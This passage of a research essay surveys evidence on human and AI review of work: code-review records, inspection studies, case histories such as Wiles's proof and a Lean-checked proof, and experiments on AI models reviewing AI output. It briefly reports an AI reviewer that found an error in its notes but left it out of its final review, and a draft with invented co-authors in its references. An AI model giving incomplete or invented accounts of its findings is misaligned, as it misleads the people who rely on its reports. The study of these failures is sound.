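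Other studies disagree about the trend. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged AI-written requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written requests. But 40.1% of AI-written requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Whether AI-written requests get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

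*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) counts only formal reviews by someone other than the author. In public repositories for AI research, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. For the most automated contributors, termed fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines declined for both kinds of pull request.

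### How reviewers spend their time

In surveys, reviewers describe more caution than these records suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written request. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another October survey, 62.5% described deeper checks of AI-written code, such as running it themselves or testing unusual cases. One respondent wrote, "I no longer review broad generated refactors in one pass." (Refactors reorganise code without changing what it does.) This is the closest description of extended deliberation in these surveys, though the respondent may only mean splitting the work into parts.

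A larger survey suggests that pressure to review quickly is one reason practice falls short. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 42% more often felt pressure to review faster, and 13% felt it less often. Similarly, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said less often. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said of developers who submit code.

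Newman and colleagues also found that 71% of respondents had shifted their attention towards design and intent. That may be a good use of limited time, because the people checking emissions figures caught most digit errors but missed most violations of the rules. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging the fix.

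It is unclear whether AI reviewers have given people more time to think. In the same survey, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster and 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, yet people who used AI found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. People with the heaviest load may be the most likely to turn to AI, which would hide a benefit.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found a similar result in public records. They compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adopting the tool, maintainers reviewed about 10% more requests and about 14% more comments per request.

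Xu and colleagues also estimated how likely an open request was to merge at any given moment. A Copilot review was associated with a 4% higher likelihood for human-written requests and a 21.5% lower likelihood for requests from bots. Most of those bots were simple programs following fixed rules, so the second figure is weak evidence about work by language models.

Merge rates are a poor measure of review quality. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that 45.2% of pull requests merged when only AI systems had commented, compared with 68.4% when only people had. This could mean that AI comments are less useful, or that people don't comment on requests they don't intend to merge. Direct tests are needed to measure how well AI reviewers find errors.

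### Waiting and thinking

A programmer opens a pull request on Friday at four. Her colleague first sees it on Monday at three, reads it once for nine minutes and approves it. The records show a 71-hour review with only nine minutes of active time. The colleague could not have been thinking about the code over the weekend, because he hadn't seen it.

*Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) describes a scheme that divides this elapsed time into the wait before review, the review, the wait after approval and the merging. Even the review phase includes time when the reviewer is busy with something else or waiting for the author to reply. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), reviews finish sooner when the queue is short, the change is small and the author is experienced. In one project, Rails,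 more than 40% of requests took over ten days to close.

Porter and colleagues tracked inspections more closely than most because they had a researcher on site. The median inspection took 21 working days from the request until the code's author had finished the repairs. The code units averaged about 300 lines, and reviewers generally spent no more than two hours reading one, which is little more than 1% of 21 eight-hour days.

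At the company that doubled its output, AI-written requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after adjustment for size, author and month. They also drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. He et al. attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewers but also see signs of greater engagement. Extra thought may account for some of the delay, but the amount can't be determined from the records.

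*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that reviews can take longer while reviewers think less. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, while the time their reviews took grew 3.5 times. The study suggests that they had longer queues and inspected less, so elapsed time would be a misleading measure of their deliberation. Better code from improving AI models could also explain the drop in comments, but this is less likely because the change followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar.

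Review records could provide better evidence of extended deliberation if researchers looked for reviewers who return to unchanged code a day or more after first commenting and raise a new problem, or who report an error in something they have already approved. Researchers would need to exclude cases where new information, such as a crash or a customer's complaint, prompted the reviewer to return. Even in the remaining cases, an immediate second reading might have caught the same error.

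### Reading speed and second inspections

There is more evidence on active time, most of it from before language models. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects studies of how many errors inspectors found at different speeds. The last column, calculated from the others, gives errors found per hour.

| Study | Lines read per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines | Errors found per hour |
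|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

Slower readers found more of the errors in both studies. In Russell's data, the number of errors found per hour hardly changed with reading speed, so each extra hour seems to have been about as productive as the last. At 150 lines an hour, a reader would spend two hours on a 300-line change and find about 11 errors. Someone reading at 750 lines an hour could go through it five times in those two hours, but would find as many errors only if nearly every error found on each pass was new.

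These figures may exaggerate the benefit of slow reading. Inspectors have to stop and write down each error, so code with more errors takes longer to inspect. The studies also differ in what they count as an error. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that developers at one organisation found 14% of the defects when reviewing their own code at over 700 lines an hour, while colleagues inspecting at just over 200 lines an hour found 68%. The colleagues were slower, but they also hadn't written the code, so they may not have shared the author's blind spots.

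Documents take even longer to inspect. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best inspection speed at about one 300-word page an hour. At that speed, a 40-page report would take a full working week, so the reviewer would also have several nights to sleep on it. If she found more errors than a colleague who skimmed the report in an afternoon, the obvious explanation would be the extra reading rather than the breaks.

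Porter and colleagues tested whether additional inspection finds more defects. They randomly assigned 88 inspections to teams of one, two or four reviewers, and sent some of the code to a second team. Neither larger teams nor a second team significantly raised the number of defects found per line, although single-reviewer inspections did badly enough that the researchers stopped them. The second team always consisted of different people and usually worked in parallel with the first, so the experiment tested the effect of extra reviewers rather than the effect of time between reviews. The researchers also tried having the code's author repair the known defects before the second team began, but dropped that version because it took too long.

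Inspectors in the experiment also often found completely different sets of defects, which suggests that many of their misses were not shared blind spots. After everyone had read the code alone, they met, and one reviewer explained it aloud a few lines at a time while the others listened. About 30% of the defects were found only at this meeting. The meeting gave reviewers a second look after a gap, but the discussion may be what exposed the additional defects. In an earlier study of 50 design inspections, such meetings contributed only about 5% of the defects.

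In the experiment that comes closest to testing a later second review, 31 student teams inspected a requirements document, which describes what a program must do, and inspected it again after the defects they had found were removed. Biffl, Halling and Kohle (2000), in *Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle*, conclude that a second inspection is worth considering. Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger (2001) report that the second inspection brought significantly less benefit than the first but still repaid its cost for most teams. No team did a single, longer inspection instead, which might have found the same defects.

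## Case histories from mathematics, cryptography and AI laboratories

Histories of famous errors often show what made someone look again, which code review records seldom do, even though they cover thousands of approvals. The histories can't show how often waiting works, because people retell the striking cases and undiscovered errors are missing from them. They do show that a late catch can come from time away from the work, more time spent checking, a referee's question or a new reader.

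### Two proofs with late corrections

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, an English barrister and mathematician, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. The proof stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, showed that it was wrong.

Kempe's method starts with a map on which only one country is uncoloured. If that country's neighbours use all four colours, he frees one of the colours by taking a connected block of, say, red and green countries and swapping the two colours throughout it. A single swap never gives neighbouring countries the same colour. When the uncoloured country has five neighbours, Kempe may need two swaps, and he had convinced himself that each was safe. Heawood drew a map on which the two swaps together give neighbouring countries the same colour.

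Time did not help the people who had already accepted the proof. Kempe never noticed the flaw. William Story, an editor of the journal, missed it too, although he had read the paper closely enough to publish a note alongside it on some special cases. Heawood was a new reader with his own interest in the four-colour problem. In 1896 the Belgian mathematician Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin found the same flaw, apparently without knowing of Heawood's paper. So new readers could find the error, much as a second person's guess helped more than a second guess from the same casino visitor. Nobody knows how many people checked the proof carefully between 1879 and 1890. If very few did, that is the main reason the error lasted 11 years.

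The gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was found much sooner. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles announced his proof in June 1993, after seven years of work, and six referees divided the roughly 200-page manuscript among them. One of them, Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton, spent the summer checking his part line by line and emailed Wiles whenever he could not follow a step. Wiles answered most of these questions quickly. In late August Katz asked one that Wiles could not answer, and Wiles gradually realised that he had not proved a bound that the whole argument depended on.

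Katz had attended a graduate course in the spring in which Wiles presented this part of the argument, and he had not spotted the problem. Some months passed before he refereed the manuscript, and that gap may have helped him. But he also spent far more time actively working on the manuscript than he had on the lectures, and he could stop at any line instead of keeping up with a speaker. As a referee, he also had to be able to justify every step. These differences explain well enough why he found the problem, even without the gap.

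Time away seems to have helped more with repairing the proof than with finding the error. Wiles worked on the repair for about a year, from early 1994 with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994, close to giving up, he went back to see why his method had failed and realised that an approach he had abandoned three years earlier would fill the gap. By then Wiles knew that his problem was unsolved, like the people in the incubation experiments. He had no such reason to return to the faulty step until Katz asked about it.

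### A weakness found in 60 hours

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens it. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in 60 hours, working with one researcher. HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026). The attack did not affect any system in use.

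Paganini (2026), in *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research*, compares the result with two years of human review, but those two years are elapsed time, while the 60 hours are closer to active time. The experts had other work, and nobody recorded how many hours they spent trying to break HAWK. The case still shows that a serious weakness can survive years of public scrutiny by specialists and then be found through further active work, without anyone needing to put the problem aside.

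Sixty hours of guided search is also much slower than fast AI review, in which a model checks an output in seconds or minutes. The researcher's persistence seems to have mattered. Willison (2026) quotes prompts from the project, at least some of which concerned its other target, a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. In them, the researcher complains that models don't try such problems because they assume they are impossible, and repeatedly rejects the model's attempts to settle for something easier. Someone who asked once and accepted the first reply might have concluded that there was nothing to find.

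Checking the findings took longer than the search for the HAWK attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that one of the project's results was correct, and that HAWK's designers helped verify the attack on their scheme. The researchers were actively checking during that month, so it is not evidence that time away from the work helps, but it does suggest that people can need weeks to judge output that an AI model produced in days.

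### Errors in the answer key

AI models have also exposed mistakes in work that experts regarded as finished. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with their solutions, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web, for an average of under $3 each.

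The score was lower at first because several more of Astra's answers disagreed with the specialists' solutions. The team consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own work. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

The specialists made the final diagnosis, but they went back to their solutions because Astra's answers conflicted with theirs. Astra had solved the problems from scratch rather than reviewing the specialists' solutions, and comparing the answers showed where to look. A reviewer could copy this by having a second AI model redo a calculation without seeing the first result. The method fails when both attempts contain the same mistake. Where Astra matched a wrong solution, Chandra and colleagues had no disagreement to prompt them to recheck it. Some specialists had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

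Experts can find such errors without a conflicting answer if they check everything. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit in which condensed matter physicists checked 50 questions and their solutions, all written by other experts, and found errors in 30. In a second set, of 202 expert-written questions, the audit found errors in the question or reference answer in 86 cases and errors by the AI models in only 8. Many of the mistakes in the questions and answers presumably survived because nobody had gone back to look for them.

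### A proof certified in a day

For some work, a computer can check every step, leaving the reviewer very little to deliberate about. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the 17-million-line proof with Claude. At 200 lines an hour, a careful speed for inspecting code, one person would need more than 40 working years to read it. Volunteers certified it as correct the next day.

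They could do so because the proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics as computer code. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from earlier results or from a short list of axioms. The kernel checks every step in the same way, so lapses of attention play no part. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), a log of checks from the day of release, records that the official checker had accepted all 175,187 files by the early evening. A separately written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

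The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the conditions a Lean proof of the hypothesis must meet before anyone should believe it. The code must compile, several checkers must accept the proof, and its theorem must match the agreed formal statement exactly. Computers can confirm all of this, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it.

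The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ. In Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, it amounts to this:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

If someone had mistakenly written a condition that no number can meet, such as "ζ(s) = 0 and ζ(s) = 1", the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. If someone had defined ζ wrongly, a correct proof would be about a different function. Rechecking the proof would not reveal either mistake.

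Mathematicians had dealt with this part in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported the formal statement 20 months before the proof appeared. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a known result about closely related functions, which is some evidence that the definitions are correct. Experts in Lean and number theory have since vetted the statement. They had plenty of time to deliberate, though a statement this short might have needed only an afternoon of careful checking.

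The kernel could also contain a mistake. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious bugs in it for many years, until AI models became good at looking for them in 2026. This is another case of machines quickly finding what years of human use had missed. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's developers responded by adding four more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is sound. A fault in the software that compiles the checker could still let a false proof through, so the developers also wrote a version in another programming language.

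Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, and Sutherland used Claude to run his checks, so the proof and its checks might miss the same error. The main protection against this is that the other checkers, which different people wrote in different languages, gave the same result.

People may describe a proof as "checked in Lean" without having taken all these precautions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code, but nobody had yet systematically run the tests needed to rely on it. The other 400 or so had no Lean code, and three of those have since been retracted because of a sign error. Lean would have rejected a step with a wrong sign at once. Three in 400 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that people found and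 acted on within a few weeks.

Most work that people approve has no formal statement to check it against. Nobody can yet write down in Lean what it means for a treatment plan to suit a patient or for a contract to be fair to a supplier, so reviewers of such work have to judge both the aim and the details.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

The delays in these cases were accidental, but Anthropic has announced a deliberate one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive argues for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He suggests that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

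As an experiment, Anthropic will initially wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

Amodei announced the experiment on 30 November 2026, and Anthropic had reported no results by 5 December, too soon for even one 14-day wait to have finished. Outside forecasts concern how much the waits would slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14-day waits throughout a rapid takeoff, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait far too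 short. He calculates that the waits for six generations of models would give humanity only 84 extra days, even if all progress stopped during each one.

Neither forecast bears on whether people would notice more errors in a model. The commitment restricts what Anthropic does with a new model but does not require anyone to examine it during those two weeks. Staff may use the model for other work in the meantime and find faults that testing missed, but they would then have new information. To learn whether the wait itself helps, Anthropic would have to separate its effect from those of new information and extra hours of checking.

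## Experiments on AI systems reviewing AI work

Experimenters can control everything an AI model receives and how long it works, so they can more easily find out why a second AI review helps than why a second human review does. A user can repeat a fast AI review in five main ways. She can ask again in the same session, where the model still receives the whole conversation, or in a fresh session, where it receives the output but not the conversation that produced it. She can also have the model reason longer before answering, run the same review several times in parallel and pool the comments, or switch to a different model.

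Most of the experiments use seeded errors, which researchers plant so that they can count how many a reviewer finds. Suppose a report contains five seeded errors, and an AI reviewer makes four comments, two of which identify seeded errors. Its detection rate is 2/5, or 40%. Its precision, the share of its comments that are right, is 2/4, or 50%. A score called F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 44%.

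Another reviewer might make 20 comments and find four of the five errors, giving it a detection rate of 80%, a precision of 20% and an F1 of 32%. Its F1 is lower than the first reviewer's, but someone signing off on drug dosages might be willing to read 16 useless comments to find two more errors.

### A second look in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews work better in a fresh session than in the session that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each of the 30 pieces contained five seeded errors. The 150 errors included factual mistakes, contradictions, omissions, passages that readers would misunderstand and content that would fail in its intended setting. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

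| Condition | What the model received | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

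The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). But its 1.5-point lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over the fresh session that also saw the request was only borderline significant (p = 0.057). Song therefore claims only that someone who wants a second review should get it in a fresh session.

The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but this was based on a test of only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%. In the second run, a single review in the same session scored highest. In the third, the fresh session and the second same-session review tied.

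Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because its findings may not be genuine model output. The files contain transcribed findings, not the model's raw output, and 92% of the descriptions from that run appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. That run scored only 19.4%, and including it would make the fresh session's lead over all three alternatives significant. Song could not verify the other runs either.

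A language difference complicates even the surviving result. The work was in Korean, and the model reviewed it in Korean in the original session but in English in a fresh one. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program looked for words shared with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct English comments. The scoring program may also partly explain the low detection rates.

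The experiment can't show how many errors a second review would find that the first missed, because Song scored each condition as a whole and did not track individual errors from one review to the next.

Before publishing the first version of the paper, Song had two fresh sessions review the draft. They found 25 problems, including invented co-authors in the references, but missed a false statement that the ranking held in all three runs. That error stayed in the paper until Song reused the records for later work. The fresh sessions may have seen only the draft. If so, access to the records probably explains the late catch better than the passage of time does.

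### Fresh sessions and incubation

A fresh session only removes the conversation that may have anchored the model to its first answer. Song argues that this is not incubation, because a model does not rest or work on a problem unconsciously between sessions.

The argument is right about waiting. A model without memory between sessions depends on its weights (the numbers set in training) and the text it receives, and both are the same whether someone reopens a conversation after a second or a week. The answer may vary by chance, but the wait has no effect unless the company has updated the model or the software adds something new, such as the date.

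Song also argues that if incubation were the mechanism, a delay within the same session should help, yet a second same-session review did not. But that review immediately followed the first, so it could not test the effect of a delay. A test of this would run same-session and fresh-session reviews both immediately and a week later. The delay should make no difference to either kind of review.

One explanation of human incubation is that breaks help people forget a wrong approach. To the extent that this is how breaks help, a fresh session can provide the same benefit immediately. If an AI model assumed early in a conversation that a client's figures were before tax, a fresh session would start without that assumption, while a person might need days to forget it.

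It also loses useful information, such as the client's explanation that the figures really were before tax. And it has the same weights as the first session, so any mistaken belief from training will remain.

### Errors in a model's own words

Some models correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error alone in their own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this by placing identical errors in both positions and checking whether the model still reached the right answer. The errors ranged from slips in trivial sums to faulty steps in long solutions. The size of the blind spot is

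1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with it in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is how much less often, in percentage terms, it recovers from errors in its own reply than from the same errors in the user's message. A model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models with no special training in long reasoning, and it was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025.

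Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, showed little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples, because ordinary ones rarely show writers correcting themselves and ones written by reasoning models often do. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, without a new session or further training.

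These percentages come from errors that Tsui inserted. When Tsui took errors that the models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They clearly had the knowledge to catch those errors but had let them through earlier. A fresh session of the same model may therefore miss most of the errors it made itself, although newer models could do better.

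### Longer reasoning as a check

Adding "Wait" is also a simple way to make a model reason for longer. In *It's Not That Simple*, Wu (2025) added it repeatedly with five models on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. In a closer study of four of them, the first "Wait" left between 70% and 99% of answers unchanged and raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. Some answers switched back and forth. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model answered incorrectly, then correctly, then incorrectly again. A user without an answer key would not know when to stop adding "Wait".

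"Wait" probably helped much more in Tsui's experiment than in Wu's because the models already knew how to fix many of the planted errors. Most of the competition problems were too hard for most of Wu's models. Missing knowledge also seems to have limited the Hamilton doctors.

Reasoning models sometimes change approach partway through a solution without being told to. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million solutions, mostly from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models, and found such changes in 6.3% of them. The smallest model solved 14% of maths problems when it changed approach and 33% when it did not. Harder problems probably cause more changes, but attempts with a change were still correct less often than attempts at the same problem without one. GPT-4o, an older but much larger model, showed the same pattern.

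Telling the smallest model to reconsider worked better, raising its accuracy in maths from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers (50,574) and spoiled about 23% of the right ones (23,500). The model gained overall because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If a model that began with 90% right changed its answers at the same rates, it would correct about 2 answers in every hundred and spoil about 21. A stronger model would probably spoil far fewer, and some of the changes come from the randomness of answering twice. Still, the gain from rechecking weak work is a poor guide to what rechecking would do for work that is mostly right.

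Irrelevant text can shorten a model's checking. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad maths problems. All five models it tested reasoned less: Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning was 43% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. In a related Qwen model, reasoning shrank by 12% before the first candidate answer and by 36% after it, where checking takes place.

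The researchers then took reasoning that models had produced after reading the Shakespeare and added an instruction to check everything again. Gemma 4 reached 71.8% accuracy when they removed the Shakespeare before this check and 68.3% when they left it in. Qwen3.5 reached 69.3% and 68.5%, respectively. The reasoning under review was identical in each comparison, so this is cleaner evidence than Song's that removing old text can improve a check, though Qwen3.5 gained only about three problems in 400. Less checking also doesn't always reduce accuracy much. The largest cut, 74%, was in Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning about science questions after an unrelated exchange, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

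Identifying an error may not be enough for an AI model to fix it. In *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), eight models had to write new trick puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. AI judges identified the failures, and each model explained what had gone wrong before trying again. The share of valid puzzles rose from 23% to 44%, but about 85% of the failed second attempts failed in the same way as the first, for example by reusing a well-known puzzle. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to luck on the second try. Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than the others. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date.

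*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when criticizing earlier attempts works better than starting again. For example, a ten-step solution with two choices at each step and only one correct path has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths, so blind attempts take 1,024 tries on average. If the model can identify its first wrong step after each failure, it settles at least one more step every time and succeeds by the eleventh attempt. If it can only identify mistakes near the end, it rules out very few paths per attempt. Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this result that allows for unreliable criticism. The result concerns solving problems, but it should also hold for repairing a flawed report, where finding a wrong assumption on page 2 would help far more than finding an odd total on page 30.

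### Several runs and several models

Running the same model several times, like a person taking a second look, should catch errors it missed by chance but not those it consistently misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran each general-purpose model three times. The repeats found no additional errors. Song's results suggest some randomness, since the fresh session's F1 ranged from 23.7% to 37.2% over three runs on the same work. Litvak did not vary the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, so it is still unclear whether repeated runs help.

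More reasoning had no consistent effect in Litvak's test. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with high reasoning effort and 66 without it, while GPT-5.4 caught 56 with it and 60 without it. Differences this small could be due to chance.

Combining different models helped much more. The best single model found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the general-purpose models together found 91. Adding two commercial reviewing tools brought the total to 93. The seven errors that no model or tool found were all omissions, such as a missing statement that the authors had reported every measure they took.

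Even so, the models miss many of the same errors. The best one missed 29, and the other eight model configurations in Litvak's results found only 20 of those between them. If all nine had missed errors independently of one another, the other eight would almost certainly have found all 29.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also found that different models catch different errors. It compared three models running the same reviewing software on papers with planted errors. Only about 32% of the errors found by at least one model were found by all three.

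Studies of other tasks find more overlap between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one large test, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. If this still holds, a second model may add less as a reviewer as models improve.

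*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. Under the noise-and-bias model used for the Dutch casino guesses, if every pair of forecasters has an error correlation of r and their errors are equally large, averaging any number of forecasts is at most as accurate as averaging 1/r independent ones. This limit is about 1.3 independent forecasts for these AI models and 5 for people with a correlation of 0.2.

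Combining models by majority vote can be less accurate than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, and the majority vote was correct on 84.3%, although at least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions. When several models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

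Reviewers of a document don't have to vote, so they can keep a comment that only one model made. But the systems in Litvak's table made a total of 3,641 comments on ten papers, and somebody would have to sort them. Many were duplicates, and some were about real flaws in the original papers. Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

### Instructions and lookups

Changing what a model is told to check can matter more than repeating the review. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or 978 lines of instructions on checking mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems.

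| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The instructions raised Claude's detection rate by 17 and 28 percentage points, far more than any difference between Song's conditions. The researchers also had these systems review clean copies of the papers. For most systems, a panel of AI models, helped by automatic checks, judged fewer than 10% of the comments clearly false. The rate was much higher for comments about mathematics, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

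Access to sources helped only if the system used it. Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and download papers, never retrieved a cited paper. With detailed instructions, it caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while a system that the researchers built to read the cited papers every time caught 47%. The researchers' system had no such advantage in machine learning, possibly because the models had already learned that literature.

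*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on drafts that each contained one wrong figure, such as one from the wrong period or company. The model caught none of the errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all with nine. Each level had only 25 faulty drafts, but the pattern is clear. The model could not detect a plausible but wrong figure by rereading the draft, however many times it did so.

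The experiment also counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so checking everything is worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. A reviewer with limited time could use the same calculation to decide whether to open the sources.

*ProReviewer* (2026) reported low detection rates on 115 papers with one planted logical error each. Its own system caught 27% of the errors, and three others, built on a large Qwen3.5 model, caught 15% to 21%. ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of its final review, so a user might find more errors by reading the notes.

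Detection rates can also go out of date within months, and newer models don't always catch more errors. Litvak found that, without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 60 errors in March and GPT-5.5 caught 66 in June, but Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer in June than Opus 4.6 had in March.

### People and AI models reviewing the same work

AI models can find natural errors that people have missed. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 mathematics and computer science papers that their authors had later corrected or retracted. The model found more than half of the 29 errors, all of which the authors had overlooked before releasing the papers, so a fast AI review could have prevented many late corrections. But people eventually found all 29, so the test leaves out errors that nobody has noticed yet. Some of the corrections may also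 have been in the model's training data.

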